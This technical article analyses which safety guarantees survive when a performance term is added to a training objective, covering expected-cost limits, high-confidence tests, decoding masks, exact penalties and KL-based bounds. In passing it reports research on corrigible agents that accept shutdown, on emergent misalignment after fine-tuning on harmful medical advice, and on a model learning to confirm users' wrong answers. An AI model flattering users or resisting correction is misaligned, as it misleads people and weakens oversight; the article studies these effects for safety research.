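# Which safety guarantees survive adding a performance term to the training objective

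## Safety guarantees, performance terms and trade-off weights

In machine learning, a safety guarantee is a mathematical statement that, under stated assumptions, limits how often or how badly a system does harm. One example is a proven ceiling on the average harm per response. Developers seldom train a system for safety alone, because an assistant that refuses every request is harmless but useless. They add a performance term, P, which rewards capability or helpfulness, and multiply it by a trade-off weight, w, so that training maximises "safety plus w times P". The original proof covered an objective without that term. Whether the guarantee survives the addition depends on how strong it was and what made it true.

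### Policies, rewards and costs

A policy is the rule by which a system picks its actions. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines it as a function from states to probability distributions over actions. In a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text the model has produced so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Treating the whole response as a single action is often simpler, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) sets up the problem this way. The policy, written π, then gives each response y to a prompt x a probability π(y | x). Much of the difficulty with guarantees arises because a policy that has answered well every time it was observed can still give a small probability to a terrible answer.

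A reward is a score for how desirable a response is, and a cost, c, is a score for harm or rule-breaking. The expected cost, E[c], is the average of c over users' prompts and the policy's responses. If c is 1 for a dangerous response and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of a dangerous response. For language models, developers usually train a reward model and a cost model on human judgements, and a guarantee about c is then a guarantee about the cost model's scores.

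The constraint level d is the highest cost that the developers allow, and a policy that meets every constraint level is feasible. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, explain how a constraint level differs from a trade-off weight. Because d has the same units as the cost, anyone can check a measured cost against it. A weight sets only the rate of exchange between cost and performance, so it does not directly set the final cost. Many papers put the weight on the cost instead of on performance and maximise "P minus lambda times c". If safety means minus c, dividing −c + wP by w gives this form with lambda equal to 1/w, so a large w and a small lambda express the same emphasis on performance.

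The reference policy, π_ref, is an earlier version of the model that developers keep for comparison, usually the version from just before reinforcement learning began. To measure how far the new policy has moved from it, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ], summed over all responses y.

The KL divergence of the new policy from the reference policy is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the log of the new policy's probability divided by the reference policy's. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. Suppose the reference policy answers a question "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and the new policy answers "yes" nine times in ten. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Because the new policy's probabilities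 weight the average, a response it rarely gives adds little to the total, even if that response has become many times more likely.

### How training and decoding combine the terms

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a model that can already follow instructions. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. Lambert explains that a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, while a smaller one lets it move further away to increase reward. The reward is the performance term. Safety enters through the harmlessness judgements that people mix into their preferences and through the KL penalty, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as discouraging increases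 in the probability of responses that are unlikely under the reference policy.

In safe reinforcement learning, the designer defines reward and cost separately and looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is at most d. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2024) applied this scheme to language models. Annotators ranked pairs of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and the researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. They used a Lagrange multiplier as the trade-off weight instead of picking a weight by hand. The multiplier rises while the policy's expected cost is above d and falls while it is below d.

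Guided decoding changes how the system picks tokens without changing the model's parameters. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a general form in which each candidate token's score is the logarithm of its probability under the reference policy plus w times the reward for the text so far. At w = 0 the output follows the reference policy exactly, and as w grows the reward increasingly determines the output. To account for safety, the paper replaces the reward with "reward minus lambda times cost". The system can also sample several whole responses and keep the one with the highest combined score.

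### Four strengths of guarantee

A limit on average cost is the weakest of the usual guarantees. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to every prompt to have a cost of zero or less, but they limited the expected cost instead because reinforcement learning cannot readily enforce the stricter constraint. Their cost model gives safe responses negative scores, so very safe responses can offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) named this effect "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, the responses to two prompts cost −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which is within the limit, but one of the responses is unsafe. They also found the effect in training. They started with a model whose average cost already met the limit even though nearly half its responses were unsafe, and further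 training against that limit did not make it safer.

This cancellation cannot happen if the cost is never negative. With the 0-or-1 cost, keeping the expected cost at or below 0.001 means the probability of a dangerous response is at most one in a thousand. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks safety in three levels. Constraints that always hold are at the top, followed by constraints that hold with a stated probability, and then by methods that merely encourage safety. It puts every expected-cost limit on the lowest level. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a similar ranking and places most research on that level too. The ranking is fair for costs that can cancel, but a little harsh on limits for non-negative costs. Even with a non-negative cost, a limit on the average doesn't guarantee that any single case is safe, and *Physical AI* (2026)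 gives this as a reason to add protection at each step while a robot is running.

Developers estimate a model's expected cost from a sample, and the estimate may be too low by chance. A guarantee with stated statistical confidence accounts for that risk. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) describes HC-RLHF, a method that sets aside part of the data, trains a candidate model on the rest, and uses the reserved part to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's expected cost. If the bound meets the limit, the procedure returns the model; otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The probability of returning a model whose true expected cost exceeds the limit is at most δ, which the user chooses in advance. Setting δ to 5% gives 95% confidence that the average cost is within the limit, but it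 doesn't mean that 95% of responses are safe. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction for its own theorem, in which the stated probability concerns the randomness of learning and the guarantee is still only a limit on an average.

A stronger guarantee covers each individual response, whose total cost must stay within the budget "almost surely", meaning with probability one. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, prove such a result for guided decoding and describe it as a probability of safety "approaching one". Their method tracks how much of the budget a partial response has left and attaches a prohibitive penalty to running out. The theorem applies to a policy that solves the resulting optimisation problem, whereas their working system, InferenceGuard, searches for good responses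 among candidates the model generates. InferenceGuard reached a safety rate of 100% on Beaver-7B-v3, which had earlier safety training, and 91.04% on Alpaca-7B, which did not. The shortfall on Alpaca-7B comes from the difference between the theorem's ideal policy and the policy InferenceGuard runs.

The strongest guarantee is that a violation cannot occur. A hard mask provides this by giving zero probability to every token that would break a rule. *Decode-Time Grammars* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses masks to prevent code from referring to things that do not exist. On one controlled set of tasks, when a model could fill in database column names freely, all 90 of its queries named a column that was missing from the database. A mask that admits only existing columns makes this error impossible, whereas prompting, fine-tuning and reweighting at best make it rare. *Attention Meets Reachability*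 (2026) proves that every output a masked decoder finishes obeys the grammar behind the mask, but the mask does not ensure that the model ever stops. An output that obeys the grammar can also be wrong, for example if it names an existing column that is not the one needed. Some rules cannot yet be enforced this way, because nobody has a grammar for dangerous medical advice.

### Four sources of guarantee

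A guarantee's strength depends on what it asserts, and its source is the reason the assertion is true. A new term in the objective can undo a proof only by changing something the proof depends on, so what the term can damage depends on the guarantee's source.

Some guarantees hold because the policy is the optimum of an objective. Suppose developers train for safety alone and must choose between a cautious policy, with expected cost 0 and performance 0, and a capable policy, with expected cost 0.02 and performance 1. The cautious policy is the optimum, and "the optimum has zero cost" is a theorem. If the developers add performance to the objective with weight w, the cautious policy still scores 0 and the capable one scores w − 0.02. At any weight above 0.02, the capable policy is the optimum and the theorem is false. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a language model that must produce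 no unsafe responses but ends up producing a few in return for a modest gain in helpfulness, even though nobody wrote that trade down.

A safety guarantee can also come from keeping the new policy close to a safe reference policy. If the reference policy's failure rate is known and the distance between the two policies is limited, the new policy's failure rate cannot be much higher. A performance term pulls the new policy away from the reference, and the guarantee weakens as the distance grows. The exception is a response to which the reference policy gives probability zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that any policy with finite KL divergence from the reference must also give that response probability zero. But language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero unless a mask forces them to, so in practice the argument has to work with small probabilities, which training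 can increase.

When outputs are restricted, the proof relies on the decoder and not on the model's preferences. A performance term can therefore shift probability among the permitted outputs but cannot bring back a forbidden one. Zhang and colleagues stress that a better model selects better outputs from those the mask permits, without changing the guarantee. Harm can still occur, for instance if a developer loosens the mask to gain performance, or if the new term happens to reward harmful outputs that the rule never covered.

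A guarantee based on a test after training doesn't depend on how the model was trained. HC-RLHF's final check uses only the candidate's costs on the reserved data, so developers can add any performance term beforehand without losing the guarantee. However, a riskier candidate fails the check more often, and the procedure then returns no model. The guarantee breaks if developers keep training after the test, pick among many candidates by their scores on the reserved data, or release the model to users whose requests differ from those in the test.

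Whether a safety guarantee survives an added performance term depends on how it was established. A bound such as "expected cost at most 0.01" may be a theorem about the optimum of a safety objective or the result of a test on a finished model. Adding a performance term changes the objective, so the theorem no longer applies. The test-based guarantee still holds if developers run the test on the newly trained model and it passes.

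### Graceful degradation, collapse and the size of a loss

A guarantee degrades gracefully if its bound loosens continuously as the performance term gains weight and still excludes outcomes worth excluding at the weights developers use. It collapses if the bound becomes false or too loose to exclude anything. Suppose a theorem caps the probability of a dangerous answer at 0.001 + w. At w = 0.004 the cap is 0.5%, which is a meaningful limit. At w = 1 the cap exceeds 1, so every policy satisfies it. The cap rises continuously between those weights, so continuity alone does not make the degradation graceful.

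The size of a safety loss also depends on whether it is measured in absolute or relative terms. Suppose an assistant's reference policy gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests. If a dangerous answer has a cost of 1 and any other answer has a cost of 0, the expected cost is 0.000001. The developers then train the assistant further with a performance term, and the failure rate rises to one in a thousand. The rate has gone up by only about 0.1 percentage points, but it is a thousand times higher. At a million requests a day, the assistant now gives a thousand dangerous answers a day instead of one.

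A bound on the rate of dangerous answers can be absolute or relative. An absolute bound limits the new rate to the old rate plus some allowance, while a relative bound limits it to M times the old rate. If an assistant originally gave one dangerous answer per million requests, an absolute bound with an allowance of 0.001 permits 1,001 per million, because the allowance is a thousand times the original risk. A relative bound with M = 2 permits two. The same absolute allowance would hardly matter for an assistant that already failed on one request in twenty, since it would raise the rate from 5% to at most 5.1%.

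## What a fixed weight preserves and which safety levels it cannot reach

The simplest guarantee for a combined objective is an absolute bound on the loss of safety. Suppose developers train a policy to maximise S + wP, where S is its safety score (higher is safer), P is its performance score, and the weight w is fixed in advance. If P always lies between 0 and a ceiling B, the resulting policy's safety score is at most wB below the highest any policy can reach.

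### How far safety can fall

To prove this, let π be the policy with the highest combined score and π_S the policy with the highest safety score. Since no policy beats π on the combined objective,

S(π) + wP(π) ≥ S(π_S) + wP(π_S).

Subtracting wP(π) from both sides gives

S(π) ≥ S(π_S) − w[P(π) − P(π_S)] ≥ S(π_S) − wB.

The last step holds because two numbers between 0 and B differ by at most B. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, but if the trained policy's combined score is e below the maximum, the same steps give a safety score of at least S(π_S) − wB − e.

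The proof makes no assumption about how the policy works or how S and P are related, so it applies to a language model as well as to a choice between two options. This generality makes the bound loose. Suppose an unsafe answer scores −1 and any other answer scores 0, so that S is minus the failure rate. If the safest policy fails once in a million answers, B is 1 and w is 0.1, the bound allows a failure rate of 0.000001 + 0.1, or about 10%, roughly a hundred thousand times the original rate.

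Without further assumptions, no proof can rule out a failure rate near 10% when performance has a weight of 0.1. For example, suppose the safest policy has a performance of 0 and another policy has a performance of 1 and a failure rate of 9.9%. The second policy's combined score is 0.1 − 0.099 = 0.001 and the safest policy's is −0.000001, so the optimum is a policy that fails on about one answer in ten. The bound is tighter when safety and performance conflict less. If the safest policy already has a performance of 0.8, no policy can gain more than 0.2, so the failure rate can rise by at most 0.1 × 0.2, or two percentage points.

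To guarantee a failure rate of at most two in a million whatever the policies, developers would need wB to be at most 0.000001. Even that would not be enough in practice, because the optimisation error does not shrink with w. An error of 0.01 in the combined score is small for neural-network training, yet it allows a failure rate of 1% at any weight. As w increases, the guarantee from the wB bound can weaken gradually for common harms, but for rare ones it becomes too weak to be useful at almost any weight that gives performance a noticeable influence.

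The ceiling B is essential. Suppose P is a sum of money or a raw reward-model score with no upper limit, and developers choose a weight of one in a million. An unsafe answer that raises P by two million adds 2 to the combined score and loses only 1 for the harm, so the optimum includes it. A smaller weight only increases the gain in P needed for this to happen. Such gains can also be rare, since one answer in a thousand that raises P by two billion has the same effect on the average.

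Developers can restore the bound by clipping P, which means replacing every value above B with B. In a task with many steps, B has to bound the total performance over all of them. If each step can add at most 1 and the task has 1,000 steps, B is 1,000, and w must be a thousand times smaller than in a one-step task to give the same guarantee.

### When safety survives exactly

Under some conditions the added term costs no safety at all. They are easiest to see with the weight on the cost, so that the policy maximises P − λc. Let c₀ be the lowest expected cost that any policy achieves, and P₀ the best performance among policies with that cost. The best of these safest policies scores P₀ − λc₀. It beats a policy with performance P and a higher cost c whenever

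λ > (P − P₀) / (c − c₀).

The right-hand side is the performance gained per unit of added cost. If λ exceeds the largest value of this ratio over all policies, every optimum has the lowest possible cost. Optimisation theorists call such a penalty exact.

For the cautious and capable policies in the earlier example, the ratio is 1/0.02, or 50, which matches the threshold of w = 0.02. If a third policy has a cost of 0.0005 and a performance of 0.1, its ratio is 200, so λ must exceed 200 to keep the cost at zero. At λ = 100, the third policy scores 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05, the cautious one scores 0 and the capable one scores −1. The threshold often depends on a policy that gains a little performance with very little harm, rather than on the most harmful policy.

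A finite decision problem always has such a threshold. With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many deterministic policies, so the largest ratio among them is finite. Choosing between policies at random does not raise this ratio, because a mixture's gain and added cost are averages of those of its component policies.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses thresholds of this kind to design a whole objective. A corrigible agent accepts correction and shutdown. In Nayebi's one-step problem, an assistant can act at once, wait for a human's approval or shut itself down. Its objective is a weighted sum of five scores, in decreasing order of weight: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The task score lies between −B and B. Nayebi proves that if the gaps between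 the weights are large enough relative to B, every optimal policy waits for approval, tells the truth and leaves the off switch usable. A finite weight is enough because a single lie lowers the truthfulness score by a fixed amount, from +1 to −1.

When training is imperfect, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the error. Nayebi bounds the probability of a failure by C(e + 4m), where e is the shortfall in optimisation, m is the largest error in the learned objective, and C is the sum of the reciprocals of three safety margins, so the smallest margin contributes most to C. With margins of 1.2, 1.2 and 0.1, C is about 11.7, and if e + 4m is 0.001, the upper bound on the failure probability is about 1.2%.

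Nayebi's multi-step version is much more restrictive than it looks. It requires every margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of all the weights, where the discount factor γ multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. But the third margin is always less than the fourth weight, which is less than a quarter of the sum, so the conditions can hold only if γ is below 1/9. An agent with that discount factor gives little weight to rewards beyond its next step.

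Discounting makes it hard to set an exact penalty in reinforcement learning more generally, because the penalty may arrive long after the mistake. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) study systems that must never enter a set of failure states. They assume that once failure is unavoidable, it happens within some fixed time T. Under this assumption, they prove that there is a finite penalty above which every optimal controller avoids failure whenever it can and performs as well as any safe controller could. The penalty they derive contains the factor 1/γ^T, where γ is the discount factor. This factor is about 194 when γ = 0.9 and the failure comes 50 steps after the mistake.

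The design of the performance term also changes the threshold. In one of the researchers' simulations, a satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When they rewarded it only for reaching a target orbit, any positive penalty was enough. When they instead rewarded it for being near the right altitude at any speed, the penalty had to be about 111, although the reward never exceeded 1. With a reward that discouraged high speeds and thruster use, the penalty had to be 136.

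*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives a formula for a similar case, in which the system receives a penalty C at every step after it reaches an unsafe state. The optimal policy is safe if C exceeds (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max, where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards for a step, and H is the number of steps within which a fatal mistake leads to an unsafe state. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, this threshold is about 0.11 if H is 10 and 6.5 if H is 200.

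Randomness also raises the penalty needed. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) consider tasks that end in either a safe or an unsafe state. Their penalty is the range of the rewards multiplied by D/C, where D is the longest expected time to reach an end state and C measures how much the agent's choices affect whether it ends up safe. With rewards between −1 and 0 and D equal to 10, the penalty is 10 if C is 1 and 200 if C is 0.05. This is the smallest penalty that works when the task rewards are least favourable. They present it as the smallest without that qualification, but a task that already rewards the safe route needs no penalty.

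If the trade-off curve is smooth, there may be no finite λ that brings the cost to exactly zero. Suppose policies exist at every cost between 0 and 1, and the best performance at cost c is √c. The gain per unit of cost is then √c/c = 1/√c, which is 1,000 at a cost of one in a million and grows without limit as the cost approaches zero. So for any λ, a small enough cost adds more performance than the penalty subtracts. Maximising √c − λc gives an optimal cost of 1/(4λ²), which is 0.0025 at λ = 10 and 0.00000025 at λ = 1,000. This is much smaller than the B/λ that the general bound permits, but it never reaches zero. If the curve instead had a slope of 40 at zero and grew less steep from there, any λ above 40 would keep the cost at exactly zero.

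Policies that must keep some randomness have the same difficulty. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. They prove that with this bonus no finite penalty reproduces the constrained solution exactly, although a large enough one comes arbitrarily close. If an unsafe action is worth 1 more than a safe one before penalties, and the bonus has a weight of 1, the policy takes the unsafe action about once in 8,100 choices at a penalty of 10 and about once in 180 million at a penalty of 20. Once the penalty exceeds some finite value, however, the policy's most probable action is the same as the constrained policy's. A system that always takes its most probable action could therefore be safe even when one that samples from the same policy is not.

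### Safety levels that no weight reaches

Developers often allow a small positive risk rather than seeking the lowest possible cost, and a fixed weight may be unable to produce that level of risk. The 2021 paper by Massiani and colleagues gives a minimal example. An agent can take a safe action worth nothing or an action that earns 1 and then leads to failure, and the rules permit it to choose the failing action 10% of the time. The optimal policy always takes the failing action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10 the two actions are worth the same, so every probability from 0 to 1 is optimal and the objective does not favour 10%.

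Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which the desired solution is not even among the ties. A model has one adjustable number, x, between 0 and π/2. Its loss (the negative of its performance) is cos x and its cost is sin x, so increasing x improves performance but raises the cost. If the constraint level d is 0.5, the best feasible x is the largest one whose sine is at most 0.5. That is π/6, or about 0.52, where the loss is about 0.87.

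If we replace the constraint with a fixed weight λ, we minimise cos x + λ sin x. The second derivative, −cos x − λ sin x, is negative inside the interval, so the minimum is at one of the ends. The objective is 1 at x = 0 and λ at x = π/2, so the two ends tie when λ = 1. Any weight below 1 gives x = π/2, where the cost is 1 and the constraint fails. Any weight above 1 gives x = 0, where the cost is 0 and the loss is 1, so the model loses performance that the constraint permitted.

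Setting the fixed weight to the Lagrange multiplier of the constrained problem does not make the method work. In convex problems, where the graphs of loss and cost curve upwards, this choice ensures that the constrained solution minimizes the weighted objective. Here the multiplier is d/√(1 − d²), or about 0.58, and the derivative of the weighted objective is zero at x = π/6. But that point is a maximum, where the objective is about 1.15, compared with only 0.58 at x = π/2.

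A plot of each policy's loss against its cost shows why the method fails. Policies with the same weighted score lie on a straight line, and the weight sets its slope. Minimising the score slides this line towards the origin until it is about to leave the set of points. The last points it touches lie on the convex envelope, the shape of a string pulled tight around the set from below. In this example, the points form a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1) that bulges away from the origin. The envelope runs straight between these two ends and touches no other points, so no weight can pick out a point on the arc between them.

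A system can reach the string by randomising between the two ends. If it uses x = 0 half the time and x = π/2 the other half, its average cost is 0.5 and its average loss is 0.5, which is lower than the loss of 0.87 at π/6. The mixture is therefore better if the constraint applies only to the average. A fixed weight still cannot select it, because at λ = 1 every mixture of the two ends has the same objective value. For the same reason, some constrained problems have solutions that no combination of rewards produces. If each deployed model must meet the constraint, the mixture fails because half of the models would have the maximum cost.

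Penalising only violations avoids the problem. Instead of λc, the developers subtract κ times the amount by which the cost exceeds d, and nothing if the cost is at or below d. Ramirez and colleagues exclude such penalties from their criticism. In the cosine–sine problem with d = 0.5, the penalised loss falls as x increases to π/6. Beyond that point it is concave, so the only other possible minimum is x = π/2, where the loss is 0 and the penalty is 0.5κ. The constrained solution has the lower penalised loss if 0.5κ exceeds 0.87, so κ must be above about 1.73. This is the exact-penalty condition again, with the gain measured per unit of violation.

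*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a result of this type. According to its theorem, the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions if κ is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier. That threshold is right when the multiplier makes the constrained solution the global optimum of the weighted objective. The multiplier does not do this in the cosine–sine problem, where a κ of 0.58 would select x = π/2. A developer who relied on the multiplier would need a penalty three times as large.

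Unreachable levels are hard to recognise in advance. Ramirez and colleagues point out that checking whether the curve bulges near the desired level requires knowing the curve there, which means already having solved the constrained problem. They also ran an experiment in which the level was probably reachable but hard to hit. They trained a linear classifier on 400 points, half from each of two classes, and required its average predicted probability of class 0 to be at least 70%, which forced it to sacrifice accuracy.

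The researchers tried 20 fixed weights from 0 to 100. They then used the same 20 values as dual step sizes, which set how quickly a Lagrange multiplier changes in response to a violation. The table shows some of the results.

| Value tried | Fixed weight: average probability | Fixed weight: accuracy | Adaptive multiplier: average probability | Adaptive multiplier: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
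| 0.001 | 50.0% | 99.8% | 59.6% | 96.3% |
| 0.1 | 50.2% | 99.8% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 99.5% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 4.6 | 88.9% | 50.3% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 50.0% | 70.0% | 84.3% |

None of the 20 fixed weights came within one percentage point of the target, but 15 of the 20 step sizes did. The other five step sizes were the smallest, and the multiplier grew too slowly with them to settle before training ended. The closest fixed weight that met the constraint overshot it by five points and gave about ten points lower accuracy than the adaptive method.

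The comparison fairly measures how much tuning each method needs, but it does not show that fixed weights cannot reach 70%. The researchers say that a finer sweep might well find a suitable weight between 1 and 2.15. The adaptive multiplier settled at about 1.83, which is an obvious candidate. In the cosine–sine example, however, no sweep would succeed, no matter how fine.

### Larger penalties and imperfect training

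With exact optimisation, raising the weight on the cost never raises the cost. Let π₁ be optimal at weight λ₁ and π₂ at a larger weight λ₂, with costs c₁ and c₂ and performances P₁ and P₂. Optimality gives P₁ − λ₁c₁ ≥ P₂ − λ₁c₂ and P₂ − λ₂c₂ ≥ P₁ − λ₂c₁. Adding these and cancelling the performances leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)(c₁ − c₂) ≥ 0, so c₂ ≤ c₁. If safety gets worse as the weight grows, the cause must be inexact optimisation during training.

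In *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) found that raising the penalty weight first increased and then reduced how often a controller met its requirement. The controller was for a hybrid vehicle that had to finish a drive of 3,605 steps with its battery charge within 0.2 percentage points of 55%. Late in training, 39.8% of drives met the requirement with a weight of 100, 79.7% with 350 and 49.2% with 1,000. They attribute the drop to the large penalty at the end of each drive, which made the gradient estimates noisy and destabilised training.

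The sweep used a single random seed, so some of the variation may be due to chance. But four seeds at the chosen weight of 350 ranged from 66.9% to 84.0%, and the results at both ends of the sweep fall well outside that range. The sweep varied the cap on an adaptive multiplier rather than a fixed weight, although the multiplier stayed near its cap at the chosen setting. The inequality above also concerns the average penalty, whereas the reported results are the share of drives that met the requirement. The experiment is therefore an imperfect test of the formula, but its practical lesson is plausible. The optimisation error e depends on the weight, and a penalty large enough to satisfy an exact-penalty theorem may be too large for the optimiser to handle.

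A simpler experiment by Nangue Tasse and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their agent had to cross a small grid to a goal without stepping into lava, and a quarter of its moves were random. Small penalties produced policies that entered the lava more often, while large penalties slowed learning. When training is limited, the best penalty can therefore be well below the largest one available.

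### Fine-tuning on task data and safety data

Developers often use a fixed weight when they fine-tune a language model, that is, train an existing model further on data for a particular task. Fine-tuning can damage earlier safety training even if the new data contain nothing harmful, so developers add a second loss on examples of safe behaviour. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) analyse this method in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*. Training minimises the loss on the task data plus a fixed weight λ times the loss on a safety dataset. Each loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the desired response.

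Developers may not have the original safety data, so they use a substitute. Chen and colleagues define the safety gap as the model's loss on the original data minus the lowest possible loss. They prove that this gap is at most a term proportional to 1/λ, plus terms that measure how much the substitute's prompts and responses differ from the originals. The first term comes from the same comparison as the wB bound. The fine-tuned model scores at least as well on the combined objective as a model that reproduces the substitute data perfectly, and dividing by λ limits how much fitting the task data can raise the safety loss.

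The mismatch terms do not depend on the weight λ. Increasing λ brings the model closer to the substitute data, but if those data lack part of the original safety training, no value of λ will recover that part.

The constant in the 1/λ term is also large. The proof uses a number C_p that limits the size of every log-probability. The paper assumes only an upper limit, which always holds for text because a probability cannot exceed 1, but the proof also uses a lower limit. Suppose the model never gives a token a probability below one in a million. A 500-token response can then have a log-probability as low as about −6,900 nats, and the bound of 2C_p/λ at λ = 1 is about 13,800 nats. By comparison, a loss of one nat per token would total only 500 nats. The theorem correctly describes how the gap shrinks as λ grows, but its numerical bound is too large to rule out any gap for long responses.

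A companion theorem limits the loss of capability on the task to at most λ times a sum over the prompts that occur in both datasets. Each prompt contributes more if its responses differ greatly between the two datasets. If the datasets share no prompts, the limit is zero, because a flexible enough model could give the right response to each prompt. The researchers tested these results on Llama-2-7B with weights from 0.1 to 0.9. As λ rose, the safety gap narrowed and the task loss grew. Fine-tuning on code, which had little in common with the safety prompts, produced the smallest loss of capability. But the "safety" dataset was Orca, a collection of general instructions and answers, so the experiment measured how well the model retained its earlier training, not how often it gave harmful answers.

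Chen and colleagues also analyse a method that needs no safety data and keeps the fine-tuned parameters within a fixed distance of the original ones. The safety gap then grows by at most that distance times the steepness of the safety loss nearby. They also prove a minimum improvement on the task, but this result holds only if the permitted distance is at least the length of the step used in the proof. In their experiments, this method kept the safety gap small but improved capability less than mixing in data did.

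SafeLoRA, a practical method in the same family, projects the parameter changes made in fine-tuning onto directions associated with the model's safety training. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compares it with ordinary fine-tuning on four datasets. On the Llama models, SafeLoRA improved safety but consistently lowered accuracy. The Qwen models did not follow this pattern, and when Qwen-8B was fine-tuned on a science dataset, SafeLoRA made both safety and accuracy markedly worse. Keeping parameters close to their original values in some directions evidently does not guarantee that the model's behaviour will stay close to the original.

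In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested what happens when the safety data cover only a small part of the situations that matter. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions (emergent misalignment). They wanted the model to learn the medical behaviour but remain well behaved elsewhere. The medical behaviour was a controlled stand-in for any behaviour that is acceptable in one context and dangerous in others. They had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to protect the model's general behaviour.

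Mixing these examples into the training data slightly reduced general alignment. Giving them more weight improved alignment but reduced performance on the medical task. The mismatch terms in Chen and colleagues' theorem suggest why the extra weight was inefficient, since the model can fit a few hundred examples closely without behaving well on other prompts. Emergent misalignment also shows a limit of the companion theorem on capability. Datasets that share no prompts need not conflict at the optimum of a perfectly flexible model, but in a real network, training on one kind of prompt changes the answers to others.

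A second experiment by Azarbal and colleagues produced a similar trade-off with harmless data. They trained a small Gemma model on problems about greatest common divisors. In some problems, a user proposed a correct answer and asked for confirmation. The model became better at mathematics, but it also began to confirm wrong answers that it could have corrected. As safety data, the researchers used examples in which an assistant rejects false claims about capital cities. Such data worked better the more closely they resembled the situation in question, and only examples about greatest common divisors prevented the model from confirming wrong answers to those problems.

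The researchers compared seven methods. In the medical experiment, the best trade-offs came from preference training on pairs of good and bad answers and from a KL penalty that kept the model's responses to the safety prompts close to those of the original model. In the mathematics experiment, the best method was one that removes the part of each task update that conflicts with the safety data, and the KL penalty was also promising. The mathematics results varied widely across six training runs, so that ranking is uncertain. The medical results differed little between runs, and a separate group working with the same data also found a KL penalty more effective than mixing in examples.

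## How much safety a KL penalty carries over from the reference policy

The KL penalty that did well in the medical experiment by Azarbal and colleagues can also limit how much more likely each individual response becomes, including rare failures. This limit comes from a different kind of proof than the fixed-weight bounds, and its strength depends on the KL coefficient β. Most coefficients in current use are too small to guarantee anything about rare failures on their own.

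### The optimum under a KL penalty

Suppose training maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The best possible policy then has a simple formula, which Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, derives in a lecture. For each response y to a prompt x,

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where r is the reward and Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and only the first earns a reward of 1, the first has a probability of 73% at β = 1 and 99.995% at β = 0.1.

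To prove the formula, write J(π) for the objective on one prompt and expand KL(π ‖ π\*). Rearranging the terms gives

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so J is highest at π = π\*.

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and R. Then exp(r/β) is at most exp(R/β) and Z(x) is at least 1, so no response becomes more than exp(R/β) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Summing the probabilities of the dangerous responses shows that a failure rate of p under the reference policy can rise to at most p · exp(R/β).

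If the reference policy's failure rate is one in a million and R = 1, the bound is 2.7 in a million at β = 1, about 2.2% at β = 0.1, and 72,000 at β = 0.04. It grows this quickly because halving β squares the factor that multiplies the failure rate. At this failure rate, the bound exceeds 1, and so rules out nothing, once β is below 1/ln(1,000,000), or about 0.072.

The worst case also nearly reaches the bound. If every dangerous response earns the full reward and every other response earns nothing, the optimal policy fails 2.2% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.999% of the time at β = 0.04.

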